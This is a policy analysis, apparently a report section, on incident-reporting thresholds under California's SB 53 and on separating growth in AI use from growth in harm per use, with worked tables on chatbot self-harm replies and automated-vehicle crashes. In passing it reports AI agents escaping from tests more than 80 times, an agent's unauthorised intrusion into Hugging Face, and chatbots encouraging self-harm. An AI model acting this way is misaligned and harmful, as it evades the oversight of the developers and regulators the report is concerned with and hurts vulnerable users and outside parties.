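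Newsom would have liked a special session, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. But the old legislature's term ended on 30 November, and its unfinished bills expired. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), legislative expert Chris Micheli says the new legislature was due to meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law, so some version of the wider trigger has a good chance of reaching the legislature in 2027.

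### Arguments for keeping the high threshold

A lower threshold would bring in more reports, but by a rough estimate a small office with a few employees could read them all. If the 80 incidents all happened within six months, and five developers each had incidents at that rate, the state would receive about 800 reports a year, or three per working day. The number could rise steeply as companies run more agents. Legislators could limit the work by requiring a quick report only when an agent affects an outside party, and a monthly list of everything else. American road safety rules already treat serious and minor crashes involving automated vehicles in a similar way.

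A better argument for the high bar comes from other industries. Wei and Heim found that mandatory rules there mostly cover severe harm, and that aviation and rail leave near misses to voluntary systems. On this view, the Hugging Face attack belonged in a voluntary system, and the mistake was failing to build one. But an unauthorised intrusion into another company isn't really a near miss, because it had a victim, even though the losses were small. A pilot who damaged another airline's aircraft wouldn't expect reporting it to be optional.

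The federal government is the other obstacle. CalMatters reports that President Trump wants to speed up AI development and called the campaign for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The White House agreement that major AI companies have signed is non-binding. California can still amend its own law despite Trump's opposition, but a wider trigger would mean the law no longer matched those of New York and Illinois. Companies could use the differences to argue for a single, weaker federal rule. New York could reduce those differences fairly quickly, since its new office may be able to add reporting requirements by regulation.

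There is also a case for waiting. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the legislature might replace its threshold just before the first evidence on how it works arrives. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies, and warn that acting too early could entrench rules that don't work. But they also say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.)

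### What evidence would settle the question

The most useful evidence is in the files of the Office of Emergency Services. Nobody outside the state government and the companies knows how many critical safety incidents developers have reported under SB 53, which clauses they cited, or how the office responded. If the office received no reports in a year when one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the law's reporting trigger is almost certainly too narrow. A few reports under the deception clause would suggest that the law works better than its critics think.

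The office must publish its first anonymised summary in 2027, but the summary may not reveal much. CalMatters (2025) noted that companies can have trade secrets removed even from the reports that the governor and legislators see. To judge the law, readers would need to know at least when each incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the report arrived. They would also need to know whether the office did anything it wouldn't have done based on news coverage alone.

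Large developers send the office quarterly summaries on internal use, which are a second source. If OpenAI's summaries in the first half of 2026 mentioned agents escaping from tests, the state had a warning before July and didn't act on it, a problem that a lower threshold can't fix. If they didn't mention this, either OpenAI didn't know about the escapes or the summaries weren't informative enough. Only somebody with access to the confidential files, such as a legislative committee, can find out which.

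The lawsuit might produce the best evidence if it forces OpenAI to hand over a dated list of the 80 incidents. Officials could then apply each proposed trigger to the list and count the reports it would have generated. They could also check how many of the more serious incidents, such as those at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, followed smaller failures that the trigger would have caught. A trigger would be easy to defend if it flagged the irregular activity in May and also produced 20 reports of minor incidents, but not if it produced 80 reports and gave no warning before July.

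## Whether harm and deployment can be measured well enough to trigger alerts

An alert based on harm needs a count of harms, and an alert based on a rate of harm also needs a count of uses. For most AI systems, the only public count of harms comes from news reports. That count can rise because systems become more harmful, because more people use them, or because journalists look harder:

**reported incidents = use × harm per use × share of harms reported**

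A regulator who sees only the number of reports can't tell which of the three has changed.

### What the incident counts leave out

The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection that relies on volunteer submissions, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects news in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. By late November 2026, the OECD listed about 19,470 incidents and hazards.

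The AIID's count rose by 55% in a year. It would have risen just as much with no change in harm if journalists had gone from noticing 40% of incidents to noticing 62%. In a business survey in the same Stanford report, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents stayed at 8%, but half of those affected had three to five incidents in 2025, up from 30%.

A few people's interests can also affect the count. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched the local news there for older cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An automatic alert based on each country's monthly count could have flagged Kosovo because of one editor's search.

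*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the cases that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would enter the database.

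Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers are the most likely to be recorded. If a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises some postcodes without drawing attention, the harm may never be recorded. Incident counts are therefore least reliable for slow, widespread harms.

Databases can also overcount. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may be counted as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

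### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate growing use from growing danger. It compares two periods, usually two years, in four steps:

1. **Define the question.** The analyst specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period.
2. **Estimate harm and exposure for each period.** Official counts are best. Without them, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a range. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. Incident databases provide a minimum for the amount of harm.
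3. **Compare the trends.** If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per use has risen.
4. **Classify the result.** The combination of trends suggests a response.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Receding: continue the current approach |

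Mengesha and colleagues' main example is US users seeking support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They count a reply as harmful if it encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. There is no public count of these replies, so they estimated the number of weekly US chatbot users and multiplied it by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning, and then by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's tests. Another example uses crash reports for automated vehicles.

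| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Miles driven by automated vehicles | 57 million | 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 |

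Both cases come out as "mitigating": total harm grew, but harm per use fell.

The estimate of 4 million harmful replies is probably much too high, because the share of poor replies comes from tests on "challenging" conversations. The trend is more believable than the total if the error was similar in both years. But Mengesha and colleagues applied the same 0.15% to both years, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in users. If people also became more willing to discuss suicide with a chatbot, exposure more than tripled.

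The vehicle estimate is stronger because NHTSA counts the crashes, but Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage from a trade association's figures and Waymo's public announcements. They had two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%, and used the average. Using only one would put the 2025 mileage at roughly 234 million or 137 million, and the crash rate at about 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, both below the 2024 rate. However, NHTSA ended most duplicate reports in June 2025, which may account for part of the fall.

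### How uncertain the estimates are

The analyst expresses the uncertainty in each estimate as a factor, *u*. The true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. If *u* is 2, an estimate of 4 million has a range of 2 million to 8 million. A computer draws random values from these ranges many times and classifies each draw.

For the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues used a factor of two for harm and 1.5 for exposure. The result was 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. The result for the vehicle case was 91% mitigating, mainly because the factor for crash counts was only 1.1. All these factors are rough judgments.

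These percentages aren't plain probabilities, which matters if a regulator wants to use them for alerts. With the published inputs, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in 14%. The difference, just under 70%, is the total weight the method can assign to the four categories, and the rest is labeled unclassifiable.

The unadjusted figure is the right one for deciding whether to issue an alert. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, the unadjusted 14% for "escalating" would justify an alert, but the adjusted 9.8% would fall just short.

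The method works worst for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to apply it to AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, using breach data from the telecoms company Verizon, but left the case unclassified. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and about 70% of the sector's records lacked the firm's size. Nobody counts the attacks that fail, so exposure is unknown too.

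Scams that use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or voices) are similarly hard to count. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025, up from 48,000. Only 6% of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but 85% involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The true share involving AI could be almost anywhere between those figures.

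Comparing whole years also misses a harm that rises and falls within a single year. A surge like the one in Grok's sexualised images could be over before anyone made the comparison. The method suits an annual review better than an alarm, and a regulator who needs a quick answer would do better with sequential tests on incoming reports.

### When incidents double and use triples

The choice of measure can change the answer. In an invented example, a chatbot grows from 100 million users to 300 million in a year, and the serious injuries linked to it, each a separate incident with one victim, rise from 60 to 120.

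| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Threshold | Alert due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million | 200 million | In year 2 |
| Serious injuries | 60 | 120 | 100 a year | In year 2 |
| Injuries per million users | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | In year 1 only |
| People hurt in one incident | 1 | 1 | More than 50 | Never |

The total has doubled, while the rate has fallen by a third. The total is now high enough to trigger an alert, but the rate no longer is. A rule based only on a rising rate would not trigger an alert in the second year.

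The total number of people hurt is the better guide to how much harm there is to prevent and how many hospital beds the victims need, while the rate of harm is more useful for judging whether the developer's safeguards are improving. A regulator would be wise to set a limit for each, so that a developer can't escape scrutiny by pointing to a falling rate while the number of people hurt doubles. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that a harm described as "mitigating" can be large and growing.

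A falling injury rate may not mean that the product has become safer. Suppose the original 100 million users still suffer 60 injuries a year, while 200 million newcomers, who use the chatbot mostly for homework and recipes, suffer another 60. The newcomers lower the average rate, but no one's risk has fallen. A figure for all chatbot users could similarly hide an increase in injuries among teenagers on companion apps.

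The example also assumes that the share of injuries reported stayed the same. Without that assumption, the doubling in reports could mean that the product became safer or more dangerous. If the share doubled because of press coverage, actual injuries didn't increase and the rate fell by two-thirds. If it halved, actual injuries quadrupled and the rate rose by a third.

### Scoring severity with language models

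Applying a severity threshold requires judging how bad each incident was. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to do this for the AIID's reports, which are becoming too numerous for people to classify by hand. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), a model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. In a second request, it scores severity in each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The model receives only structured information about the harms when scoring, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong scores.

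Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had scores that differed from a human's by one or two points. The scale ran from 0 to 10 until an update, described in AI Incident Tracker (2025), shortened it to 1 to 5 and reclassified every incident. On the shorter scale, a one-point error is more likely to determine whether an incident crosses a threshold.

MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of how closely eight models matched human experts in classifying incidents. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents in five ways, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers compared the models' classifications with that consensus. For ratings with a natural order, they measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A score of 1 means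 perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| What they classified | Ratings per reviewer | Agreement between the two humans (kappa) | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | 100 | 0.31 ("fair") | Several matched or beat the human score |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act | 10 | 0.56 ("moderate") | Four of eight did worse than chance |
| Cause | 30 | Doesn't apply | All beat the human level |
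| Broad type of risk | 10 | Doesn't apply | Most were close to the human level |
| Narrower type of risk | 10 | Doesn't apply | The strongest models were slightly below the human level |

After the researchers clarified the instructions on the EU's risk levels, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human level in all five. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time when asked repeatedly, while the least consistent did so 69% of the time.

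The severity result offers limited reassurance because 0.31 is a low standard to match. The comparison also favours the models somewhat, because each reviewer had helped to write the consensus and would probably have agreed with it more than with the other reviewer. The researchers also tested the improved instructions on the same ten incidents they had used to improve them, so a new sample might give a worse result. They plan a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

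If two experts agree this weakly, whether an incident reaches "level 4" may depend on who rates it. Mylius's list of ten categories also has none for psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues used a five-level scale, on which Grok's deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 in several categories and 4 in none. The scale had no method for combining scores across categories.

Severity scores seem good enough for sorting reports and deciding which to read first, but a legal duty is safer if it depends on facts that two people will record the same way, such as a death or a night in hospital.

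### Who holds the missing data

Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger can't work if nobody holds the data it needs. For AI, most of the data exists, but different organisations hold different parts of it.

| Who | What they know | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Number of users, conversations, model versions | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Hospitals and coroners | Injuries, diagnoses, causes of death | Whether a chatbot played a part |
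| Police and the FBI | Arrests, complaints, money lost | Failed attempts, and often whether AI was involved |
| NHTSA | Crashes involving automated vehicles | How far the vehicles drove |

Developers could most easily supply the missing usage figures, for example through the monthly user reports that the JRC researchers propose. The AI Act already requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Under the Act, incident reports also go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine them.

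Companies would need common definitions before anyone could compare their figures. OpenAI reports signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning, while Anthropic reports "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with these. OpenAI's tests suggest its newer models handle conversations about self-harm better, but Anthropic found that severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Chatbots may be improving in one respect and getting worse in another, or the companies may be measuring different things.

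Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues say this became possible only once banks agreed on categories of loss and reported them consistently. They want a similar system for AI that issues an alert when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the AIID, also calls for common data fields and for "nowcasting", or estimating current harm from incomplete data.

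Pooling data would reveal much smaller changes. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the AIID found six individual US cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in 2025. If six cases a year were normal, the rate would have to more than double before the increase could be distinguished from random variation. If hospitals asked patients about chatbot use and together recorded 900 relevant cases a year, a 10% increase would be detectable. The hospitals could share monthly totals by age group without giving developers anyone's medical records.

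Shared totals would show whether harm is growing faster than use, but they wouldn't prove that a chatbot caused it, because people in distress may be more likely to confide in one. If a company replaces its default model and self-harm cases among its users jump the following week, with no similar jump among users of other chatbots, the update is the likely cause. A regulator could make that comparison only if the company disclosed the date of the update and hospitals recorded which chatbot each patient used.
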